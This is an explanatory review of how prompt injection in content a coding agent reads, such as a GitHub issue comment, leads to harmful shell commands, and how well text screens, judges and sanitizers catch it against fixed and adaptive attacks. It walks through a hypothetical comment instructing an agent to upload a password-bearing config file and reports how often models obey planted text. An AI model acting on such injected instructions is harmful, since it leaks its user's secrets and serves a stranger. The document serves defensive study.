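# Can screening text for injected instructions protect coding agents from harmful shell commands?

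## How text a coding agent reads becomes a shell command

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work for a person. It reads and edits a project's files, looks things up on the web and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that developers use to install packages, run tests, move files and send data over a network. Much of what it reads comes from strangers. On the code-hosting site GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public project.

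Prompt injection is text from a third party that a model treats as an instruction. Researchers call it indirect when the text arrives in content the agent reads rather than in the user's message. Some defences, called text screens, look for injected instructions in the incoming text and drop, rewrite or flag them. Others, called execution-level guards, act on the command. A reviewer decides whether it may run, or the operating system limits what it can access.

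The idea of the indirect attack dates from early 2023. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could plant instructions in material an application would later retrieve. They pointed out that earlier work had assumed the attacker was the user. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines, and found that effective defences were lacking.

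### From a comment to a command

In a hypothetical case, a developer who runs a small web shop asks a coding agent to fix the crash in issue 12, where the export button fails. A stranger has commented below the bug report, asking any AI assistant working on the issue to send the project's configuration file to an outside address. The file contains the shop's database password.

The developer never deals with the model directly. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, provides its tools and manages the text it receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for the command line. Applied to issue 12, it runs like this:

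1. The harness assembles a prompt from a list of items: standing instructions from the vendor (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, notes on the working directory and, at the end, the developer's request. Each message carries a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it.
2. Software turns the prompt into one sequence of tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model continues the sequence. Its output is either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here it asks for the text of issue 12.
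3. The harness fetches the issue, comments included, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. The model produces its next request. If it treats the stranger's comment as an instruction, that request names the shell tool and gives a command that uploads the configuration file. This is a command proposal. So far it is only structured text, with fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit.
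5. The harness runs the command, appends whatever it prints, and goes round again until the model writes a closing message. The developer reads that the export button works.

The harness labels the fetched issue as tool output, but the label reaches the model in the same sequence as the issue's text, and nothing outside the model enforces it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) describe the root of the problem as the model receiving instructions and data in one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to tell them apart. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so a comment that gets in once remains in the prompt at every later step until the harness condenses the conversation to save space. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

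What the command can do depends on the permissions it runs with, which by default are the developer's. Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, says the agent can run "any command you could run". Agents that run unattended on GitHub often have more access than that. Nakibly and Babo mention tokens that can write to the repository, a shell on the build server and access to stored secrets. They also cite early attacks on AI code editors that succeeded up to 84% of the time.

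### Where a defence can act

A defence can filter text before the agent fetches it, as GitHub does for its Copilot cloud agent. GitHub removes text inside HTML comments, which its website never displays, and withholds comments from users who lack write access to the repository. The second rule would block the stranger's comment on issue 12, but it would also block a stranger's careful steps for reproducing the crash.

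After the harness fetches the issue, it passes the text to the text screen and adds only the screen's output to the prompt. This is the last step at which the comment can be kept from the model.

If the comment gets through, the model may still ignore it and keep working on the export button. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, had a language model label how two other models responded to planted text with no defence in place. GLM-5 followed the text in 12.9% of runs, explicitly resisted it in 25.1% and did not visibly engage with it in 61.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed it in 12.0%, resisted in 44.3% and did not visibly engage in 43.4%. These attacks tampered with a task already under way, for example by changing the amount of a refund, so the rates can't be applied to shell commands. But they show that models often ignore or refuse planted text without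 a defence, and any screen has to improve on that baseline.

Command review happens after the agent proposes a command and before the harness runs it. The reviewer can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, and it need not have read the comment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool outputs. In Anthropic's example, which is close to the invented case, a file contains an instruction to post a secrets file to a web address, and the agent tries to follow it. The reviewer never sees the instruction, but the upload still fails review because it does not fit what the user asked for.

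Isolation lets the command start but limits what it can reach, usually with a sandbox. Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* distinguishes sandboxing, which controls which resources a process can access when it runs, from approval, which controls whether an action can run without confirmation. For issue 12, the upload command would run but fail because it could not open the file or could not connect to the outside address.

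### Kinds of text screen

The simplest text screen matches phrases. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists keyword filters and regular expressions (search patterns for text) as the two usual forms. These screens can flag harmless text on GitHub, where programmers also write about attacks. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for 3,721 typical injection phrases, then excluded the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners. Of the 123 remaining candidates, 116 were false alarms, including 53 that were ordinary English and 29 that were vulnerability reports or security discussions quoting someone else's attack.

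A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to score text, typically between 0 and 1, and flags anything above a threshold. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen such detectors with 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that drive coding agents. They take in 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, so a long source file must be split. Nearly all of them also run without the user's request, so the detector would receive the text of issue 12 but nothing about the export button.

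A language model used as a judge can be shown the user's request along with the text to be screened. Liu gave two general-purpose models the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first token of the reply. The verdict depends on how the question is worded, because a comment that corrupts the result while staying within the user's task may not count as something the user had not asked for.

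Sanitizers remove the suspicious part of a text and pass on the rest. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) sets two goals for them, to neutralise injected instructions and to keep as much useful text as possible. Its method finds a suspicious sentence and removes it along with any suspicious neighbouring sentences. *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model and replaces the removed text with an inert placeholder. *CommandSans* (2025) works token by token and removes every instruction aimed at an AI system, whether or not it is malicious.

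That last policy is hard to apply to software work, where an agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads. Claude Code deliberately loads a file of project conventions from the repository, and a good bug report lists the commands to run. Zhang and colleagues therefore define an injection by authority instead of wording. Under their definition, content is an attack when it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. This is sensible, but hard to apply with a screen that receives only the text, because the same request to run a setup script may be routine from the maintainer and hostile from a stranger.

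Screens also differ in what they do when they flag text. In the setup Liu studied, the harness either drops the whole tool output or stops the task and asks a human. In the invented case, dropping the output would remove the bug report along with the comment if one tool call fetched both. A sanitizer would try to keep the bug report. The screen in Claude Code's auto mode leaves the output intact and adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. A false alarm then does little harm, but the comment stays in the prompt and protection depends on the model heeding the warning. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes more generally that a warning in the prompt changes the instructions given to a process but not its files, credentials or network routes.

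### Reaching the model, proposing the command, doing harm

Studies of prompt injection often report a single success figure, and it can refer to quite different events. The planted instruction may reach the model. The model may propose the command. The command may do harm. For issue 12 the possibilities are these:

| What stops the attack | Comment reaches the model | Model proposes the upload | File leaves the machine |
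|---|---|---|---|
| Source cleaning, or a text screen that removes the comment | No | No | No |
| The model itself, with or without a warning from a screen | Yes | No | No |
| Command review | Yes | Yes | No, the command never runs |
| Isolation | Yes | Yes | No, the command runs and fails |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts a success when the attacker's target string appears in the arguments of an action the agent requests, so it measures proposals. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) counts a success only when the model's response materially follows the attacker's wishes, which excludes quoting, translating, warning about or refusing the injected text. Zhang and colleagues tracked proposals and results separately. With GLM-5 and Progent, a guard that checks tool calls against a policy written by a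 model, they recorded 64 attacked calls. The guard blocked 5, and 52 achieved the attacker's aim, so counting proposals instead of results would raise the number of successes from 52 to 64.

An agent can also fail the user without doing any harm. *SPILLWAY* includes a sanitizer as well as a check on actions because a model that has read an injection may keep following the attacker's instructions instead of doing the user's task. Isolation might keep the password safe while the agent leaves the export button broken.

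### The rates

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as the study defines that goal:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attempts that reach the attacker's goal}}{\text{all attack attempts}}$$

Two other rates describe a check, whether it examines text or commands:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{attacks flagged}}{\text{all attacks}} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

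Some authors instead report the false-negative rate, which is one minus the detection rate. Adjusting the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more harmless text, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at which it was measured. Liu reports detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, reasoning that a deployed screen handles far more harmless outputs than attacks.

A high detection rate does not by itself mean fewer harmful commands. The chance that an attack ends in harm is a product:

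$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reaches model}) \times P(\text{proposed} \mid \text{reaches model}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{proposed})$$

A screen that removes text lowers the first factor, but it can raise the second if the attacks it misses are the more persuasive ones. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and the model would follow ten of them if none were screened. A detector that catches 90 attempts has a detection rate of 90%, but if the ten it misses are the ten the model would have followed, the number of harmful proposals does not change. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* scores detectors separately on successful and unsuccessful attacks, which shows whether they are missing the attacks that succeed.

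False alarms accumulate over a task. If a screen flags each harmless output independently with probability $f$, it flags at least one of $n$ with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. For $f = 1\%$ and $n = 100$, this is 63%. Real false alarms are not independent, but they still add up quickly. One detector in Liu's tests, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs on a benchmark averaging three or four outputs per task, and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. How many false alarms users will tolerate also depends on what happens after each one. Anthropic's command reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and Anthropic thinks even that rate would seriously hurt usability on long tasks if each block ended the session. A refused command therefore goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually needs only one retry.

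To "meaningfully reduce" harmful commands, a text screen must make the agent carry out fewer of them than it would without the screen under the same attacks, and its false alarms must disrupt users so little that they keep it switched on. How much disruption is acceptable is a matter of judgement. A false-positive rate of 1% per output could be tolerable if the screen only adds a warning, but unworkable if it stops a hundred-step task every time it flags something.

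## Detectors tested on fixed collections of attacks

The simplest way to test a detector is to run it on a large set of texts, some containing prewritten attacks, and count what it flags. No agent runs, and the attacks don't adapt to the detector. This favours the detector, because a real attacker can see what fails and try again. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* as upper bounds. False-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker, so these tests measure them well as long as the harmless text resembles what an agent reads.

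### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Developers tend to choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu asked whether those scores predict what the detector does inside an agent, and tested this on tool outputs that were certain to be harmless, so any flag was a false alarm. The outputs came from two benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and team chat, and τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

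To create the attacked outputs, Liu placed AgentDojo's stock attacks wherever the benchmark lets an outsider write, ran the same calls again, and counted an output as injected if it differed from the clean one. An earlier, simpler method searched each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long lines, so the search labelled every output carrying one of the attack types as harmless. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent, a separate attack collection, to product names, which sellers would write on a real marketplace. The third test set, BIPIA, puts attacks inside emails, tables and Stack Overflow answers about broken code.

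The table shows Liu's results for eight of the fifteen detectors and for both language-model judges. The detection columns use the threshold at which each detector flags 1% of the harmless items in that set. The false-alarm columns use the default threshold.

| Detector or judge | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench |
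|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (smaller) | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% |
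| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% | – | – | 4.4% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | – | – | 5.4% |

PIGuard has the highest score on BIPIA, 95.1%, but catches only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo. A team choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard. Liu points out that in 2025 Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. Horizon-Labs ranks first on both agent benchmarks but catches little more than a third of the BIPIA attacks.

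PIGuard's figure is only 2.1% because some harmless outputs in the AgentDojo test score as high as the attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of the attacks but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs. A banking tool's confirmation that it has updated a password, for example, scores 1.00, the maximum. To bring false alarms down to 1%, the threshold must be so high that nearly every attack passes too.

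Liu also compared the detectors' rankings across benchmarks, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, the correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen detectors, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, though the agent benchmarks could still be moderately correlated. The rankings by false alarms were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. False alarms measured on one agent's outputs therefore help a team predict false alarms on another's, but detection results are a much weaker guide.

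### Why a good score does not carry over

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on input structured like their training data. The best evidence comes from PIGuard, whose developers published its training data. That data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including the full emails, tables and code answers. It contains none of the attack strings Liu used for testing, but the test attacks appear in the same kinds of documents, and in the same kinds of positions, as the training attacks.

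The same training data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, this time as short standalone prompts. When InjecAgent attacks appeared inside τ-bench product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the nine it had not. Nine attacks make a small comparison group, but if training on an attack's wording helped much, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

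By contrast, the developers of Horizon-Labs trained it on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its training datasets and found no attack strings or templates from the three benchmarks. The search could find only exact copies, so the datasets might still contain paraphrases.

Training data does not explain all the results. Sheltron's developers also used agent-style data, but it catches 95.2% of attacks on τ-bench and only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2 lists no agent data, yet the model's two sizes catch between 58% and 69% of attacks across both benchmarks. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for anyone to check. Training on the right kind of text probably helps a good deal, but a detector described as built for agents still needs to be tested on the agent's own outputs.

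Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found the same problem while training detectors from scratch. The detectors were probes, simple classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activity as it processes a text. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 items and first ran the usual test, training on part of each dataset and testing on the rest. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, was 0.996 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Fomin then left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, and the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the usual test overstated the result by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

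Much of the problem comes from how people assemble these collections. After Fomin merged two near-identical datasets, eleven of the remaining seventeen contained only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier can do very well on such a mixture by learning that text formatted like one company's emails is safe and text formatted like a certain jailbreak collection is not. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset an item came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Removing the features that identified the dataset did not help, because they overlap with the features that mark an attack. The best of seven standard remedies gained 0.7 points.

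The failures are also more erratic than the averages show. With InjecAgent held out, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A developer could not have predicted either figure from the ordinary test, where both probes scored above 0.99.

Fomin ran released detectors on the same collection. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and flagged 0.4% of harmless items. ProtectAI v2 caught 8.0% of the injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless items. A detector from Deepset caught nearly all of the injections but also flagged 82.4% of harmless items, which makes it useless as a screen.

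### False alarms over a long task

The formula given earlier, $1-(1-f)^n$, gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over a hundred outputs when the false-positive rate is 1% per output. Liu's counts on the benchmark tasks provide a check. AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs, so with ProtectAI v2's false-positive rate of 30.1%, the formula predicts that 71% of tasks would stop. Liu counted 69.1%. For PIGuard, the formula also predicts about 71%, and Liu counted 59.8%. The formula is accurate enough for planning, but its predictions are a little high because false alarms cluster in certain kinds of output and tasks differ in length.

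Coding tasks are much longer than these. A coding agent can easily make a hundred tool calls, and for a task that long, even the best rates in the table look high. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of τ-bench outputs, which means about a 50% chance of an interruption over a hundred outputs. To keep the chance below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 outputs.

Tests of this size can't confirm a rate that low. Zero false alarms in 339 outputs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of nearly 0.9%, which would interrupt more than half of hundred-output tasks. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 has the best record, with no false alarms in 1,872 harmless outputs from the two agent benchmarks. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.16%, which would interrupt about 15% of hundred-output tasks. Anyone deploying a detector on long tasks would want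 to test it first on several thousand of their own agent's outputs.

This is worse when attacks are rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 82% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Users would see around 120 false alarms for every attack caught, and they would probably stop reading the warnings.

Detectors catch far fewer attacks when false alarms are held to 1%, as Akinrele and Gowda (2026) showed in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, using prompts typed by users. They trained several detectors on three public datasets. At the 1% setting, the best one, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, caught 74.4% of attacks in prompts held back from those datasets, but only 33.7%, 35.2% and 9.8% in three outside collections. The training set had only 694 prompts, and commercial products are trained on far more, so these low rates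 are weak evidence of how well those products work.

They also tested LLM Guard, an open-source security toolkit. One of the outside collections pairs real injections with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore" or "system". On that collection, LLM Guard caught 0% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% at 5%. On a collection of more conventional prompts, it did better than the detectors the researchers had trained themselves. LLM Guard's injection scanner runs ProtectAI v2, in which two other groups, using different data, found the same weakness. That model is at the bottom of Liu's AgentDojo column and caught 8% in Fomin's test.

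Choosing a detector by its overall score can also mean picking one that catches fewer attacks at a low false positive rate. On the collection with suspicious-sounding harmless prompts, Akinrele and Gowda got the best overall score from a model that only weighs word frequencies. At a 1% false positive rate, that model caught 23.2% of attacks, while DeBERTa caught 35.2%. DeBERTa's result varied widely between training runs, so the gap is less certain than it looks.

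### README files and formatting

Repositories contain a lot of text that detectors flag even though it includes no instructions to an AI system. Liu ran the detectors on about 2,500 passages from README files, the introductory pages of GitHub projects. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of them. The flagged passages contained many HTML tables, badges and links. When Liu removed the markup, PIGuard's rate fell to 5.6%, and ProtectAI v2's fell from 9.8% to 4.2%. Liu dropped two other detectors from the study because they flagged every passage.

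ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. A developer who tested it only on a few web pages or emails would have thought it safe to enable, because those tests would not have shown how often it flags tool outputs.

Small changes in how text is presented to a detector can greatly affect its results. Sheltron accepts a label for where a text came from, and when Liu labelled τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", its false alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Removing the field names from AgentDojo records cut PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of detection. These changes are easy, and a deployment should make them. If it strips markup for the detector, it should also give the agent the stripped version, so that the agent doesn't read text that was never screened.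 But these changes do not make an unsuitable detector effective. With field names removed and false alarms held to 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks.

### Judges and the wording of the question

A language model used as a judge might avoid the training-data problem, since nobody has to train it on injections. Liu's two judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate, more than most of the fifteen detectors but less than the best. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, finished its training before AgentDojo existed, so it can't have memorised that benchmark. On BIPIA, the judges caught 14.9% and 8.3% of attacks.

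The BIPIA result largely reflects the attackers' goals. Many of the attacks are instructions to do something harmless and unrelated, or to change how the assistant answers the user's own question. Liu's prompt covered only actions and tasks the user had not requested. The Qwen judge caught 69% of what BIPIA calls passive code attacks and 61% of the active ones. It caught only 1% of the attacks that alter the answer, but these matter less to someone worried about shell commands.

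Fomin measured how much the wording matters, using the same Llama model and four versions of the question:

| Wording | Indirect injections caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Question that names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Question with three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Model told it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last version flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails, so its 93% score has little practical value. A fifth version asked the model to reason step by step, and on attack texts it never produced a verdict that Fomin's software could read. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably handle that prompt better. Still, the table shows that adding one line to the instructions can greatly change the rates of detection and false alarms, sometimes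 in opposite directions, so a judge's score means little without the exact prompt.

Small classifiers do not clearly benefit from seeing the user's request. Sheltron can take the request as an extra input, although its documentation does not describe this use. With the request included, its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0% at a 1% false-positive rate, and it flagged 69.7% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

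### Program text, rule files and skills

None of the tool outputs in Liu's study came from a terminal, and the closest it comes to software work is BIPIA's code-repair task. A few other tests use text closer to what a coding agent reads.

*Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) studies agents that work out what an unknown program does. The agent's tools turn the compiled program back into approximate source code, and an attacker can leave instructions in the text stored in the program. The researchers compared a pattern search with a small classifier built on a language model. In their test, the pattern search caught 60% of the attacks with no false alarms. The classifier caught all of them, but one in six of its flags was false. The published rates fit a test set with as few as five attacks, so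 the classifier may have caught only two more attacks than the pattern search.

Their second test, which is more informative, used 20 attacked programs and two kinds of tool output from each. The classifier flagged all 20 when given a list of the program's text strings, but only 15 of 24 functions when given the reconstructed source code, where the same attacks appear among ordinary program statements. That agrees with Liu's finding that the surroundings of an attack matter as much as its words. The pattern search was even more brittle and caught none of the 20 after a minor formatting change. Nakibly and Babo abandoned phrase matching for a detector that does not rely on wording, because they wanted to find injections on GitHub however they were phrased and in any language.

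Rule files are a harder case for detectors. A rule file, such as AGENTS.md, contains project instructions that the agent loads automatically, and developers often download ones that others wrote. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, collected 100 harmless rule files and made a malicious copy of each by adding a passage meant to make the agent use an attacker's software package. They had optimised these passages to persuade agents without using any detector in the process, so the attacks count as fixed when used to test detectors.

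| Detector | Malicious rule files caught | Harmless rule files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 51% | 16% |
| PIShield | 79% | 11% |
| PromptArmor (GPT-5 as judge) | 80% | 34% |

GPT-5 flagged a third of the harmless files, even though it is far larger than the judges in the other two studies. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that rule files consist of instructions to an AI agent. A judge that looks for instructions will find them on every line, and the text alone often can't show which ones the project's owner would want. The test is limited because it covers one kind of attack, always at the top of the file, and uses each detector's standard setting instead of a common false-positive rate.

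Researchers have also begun to test detectors on skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that users install to teach an agent a task. False alarm rates vary as widely as in Liu's study. In *SkillGate* (2026), the scanner ClawVet flagged 50.4% of 1,500 harmless skill files, SkillScanner flagged 17.4%, and SkillGate's own detector flagged 1.13%. Adding a language model to SkillScanner lowered its rate to 0.73%, but that version had few false alarms because it rarely flagged anything. It flagged only 38 files in the whole test, 27 of them malicious. False alarms are also less disruptive here than in tool outputs, because a skill can be scanned once, before it is used. In *SkillScreen* (2026), a person reviews skills that receive a high score.

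Skills mix prose with program code, so a screen that checks only the prose will miss attacks in the code. SkillScreen's detector scores a skill's written instructions and leaves attacks that exist only in the bundled code to other tools. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills, covers attacks in the text, in the code and in both, and concludes that a detector has to consider the task, the code and the instructions together. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) describes two tools now in use. Skillscan-security matches known phrases and adds up a score, while skill-vetter has the coding agent inspect every file and judge whether the permissions a skill asks for fit its stated purpose. Skill-vetter's approach is close to a code review and requires a judgement that phrase matching alone could not make.

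Coding agents mostly read build logs, test results, error traces and ordinary source files, but these detector tests hardly include such text. If formatting alone can move a false-positive rate from 4% to 86%, a rate measured on airline bookings may not hold for compiler errors.

These detector tests also do not show how many harmful commands a detector would prevent. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran terminal agents with two general-purpose safety classifiers screening what the agents read. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to attack, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% with either classifier.

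## Filters tested against attackers who adapt

An attacker who plants instructions in a GitHub issue can try again if the first attempt fails. Adaptive tests simulate this by letting the attacker submit a text, observe what the defended agent does, and revise the text until a version works or the tries run out. Researchers usually count a scenario, meaning one user task paired with one attacker goal, as broken if any try succeeds. A 90% success rate then means that the attacker eventually got through in 90% of scenarios, not that 90% of the texts got past the filter. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what feedback they receive after each one.

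### Four filters and up to 800 tries

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most with previously reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were filters: Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard, which anyone can download, and Model Armor, a commercial service from Google.

The filters guarded agents in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's office, travel and team-chat tasks, where the attacker wanted the agent to take an action the user had not requested. None of the tasks involved a shell. An automated search driven by Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the attack texts. After each try, it received the agent's output, a score from 1 to 10, and the filter's verdict and confidence. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

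| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median tries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive attack, Llama 3.3 70B | Tasks completed with no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 94% | 39% |
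| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 61% | 39% |

Nasr and colleagues summarise the attacker's success rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro as above 90% against Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI v2 and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Compared with no filter, the first three lowered the success rate by only 6 to 10 points, and PIGuard lowered it by 29. The filters also raised the attacker's median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46.

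The choice of model made about as much difference as the best filter. With no filter, replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini cut the attackers' success rate from 100% to 75%. Adding Prompt Guard 2 to GPT-5 Mini did not lower it further. The reported rate was higher with ProtectAI v2 than with no filter, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the ProtectAI v2 figure leaves out goals that the filter made impossible by redacting the data the attacker wanted.

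PIGuard did better, but with it in place the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The researchers doubt that the filters would still resist attacks if they were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. PIGuard's poor detection at a 1% false-positive rate in Liu's tests supports that doubt.

People did at least as well as the automated search. More than 500 entrants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls and learned whether each attempt had worked, but they did not know which defences might be active. They produced 123 successful attacks on the filters under the strictest setting. The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common, some of which used other kinds of defence. At least one person succeeded in every one of these scenarios, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual among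 those who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

One part of the contest compared the same scenario with and without Prompt Guard 2. For five of the six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. Entrants chose how much effort to spend and probably improved as they went, so the higher success rates do not show that the filter helped them, but there is no sign that it hindered them.

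Newer models have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.3, so the table does not show the risk for agents in use today. The filters are less outdated, since Liu tested the same detectors (Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI v2 and PIGuard) in 2026. Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, though they found that combining several did not stop their own attacks.

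### Two sanitizers with near-perfect scores

Two sanitizers also appeared in October 2025, and on fixed attacks both did far better than the detectors.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to copy a tool output while leaving out any injected instructions. DataFilter also receives the user's request, which helps it decide what to keep. An earlier version, trained without the request, stopped every AgentDojo attack, but it did so by deleting anything phrased as an instruction, including instructions the agent needed.

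With the request included, DataFilter reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from over 40% to about 2%, averaged over three benchmarks. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent's model, the strongest fixed attack's success rate fell from 42.5% to zero. The agent completed 79.4% of its ordinary tasks with DataFilter and 81.4% without it.

The DataFilter researchers then ran two harder tests. They first wrote attacks aimed at DataFilter itself and chose one at random for each scenario. These attacks did not change in response to failures, although the researchers call them adaptive, and their success rate stayed at 1% or below. When the researchers instead used the search from *The Attacker Moves Second*, the success rate rose to 83%. This second test probably used Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the figures listed for the other defences, including 100% with no defence, match those that Nasr and colleagues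 reported for that model.

DataFilter was still the most resistant of the five defences in that comparison, and it did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to find injections and then removes them, let through 93% of attacks. Hand-written attacks alone would have made DataFilter look almost unbreakable. Being able to try again helped attackers much more than knowing how a defence works.

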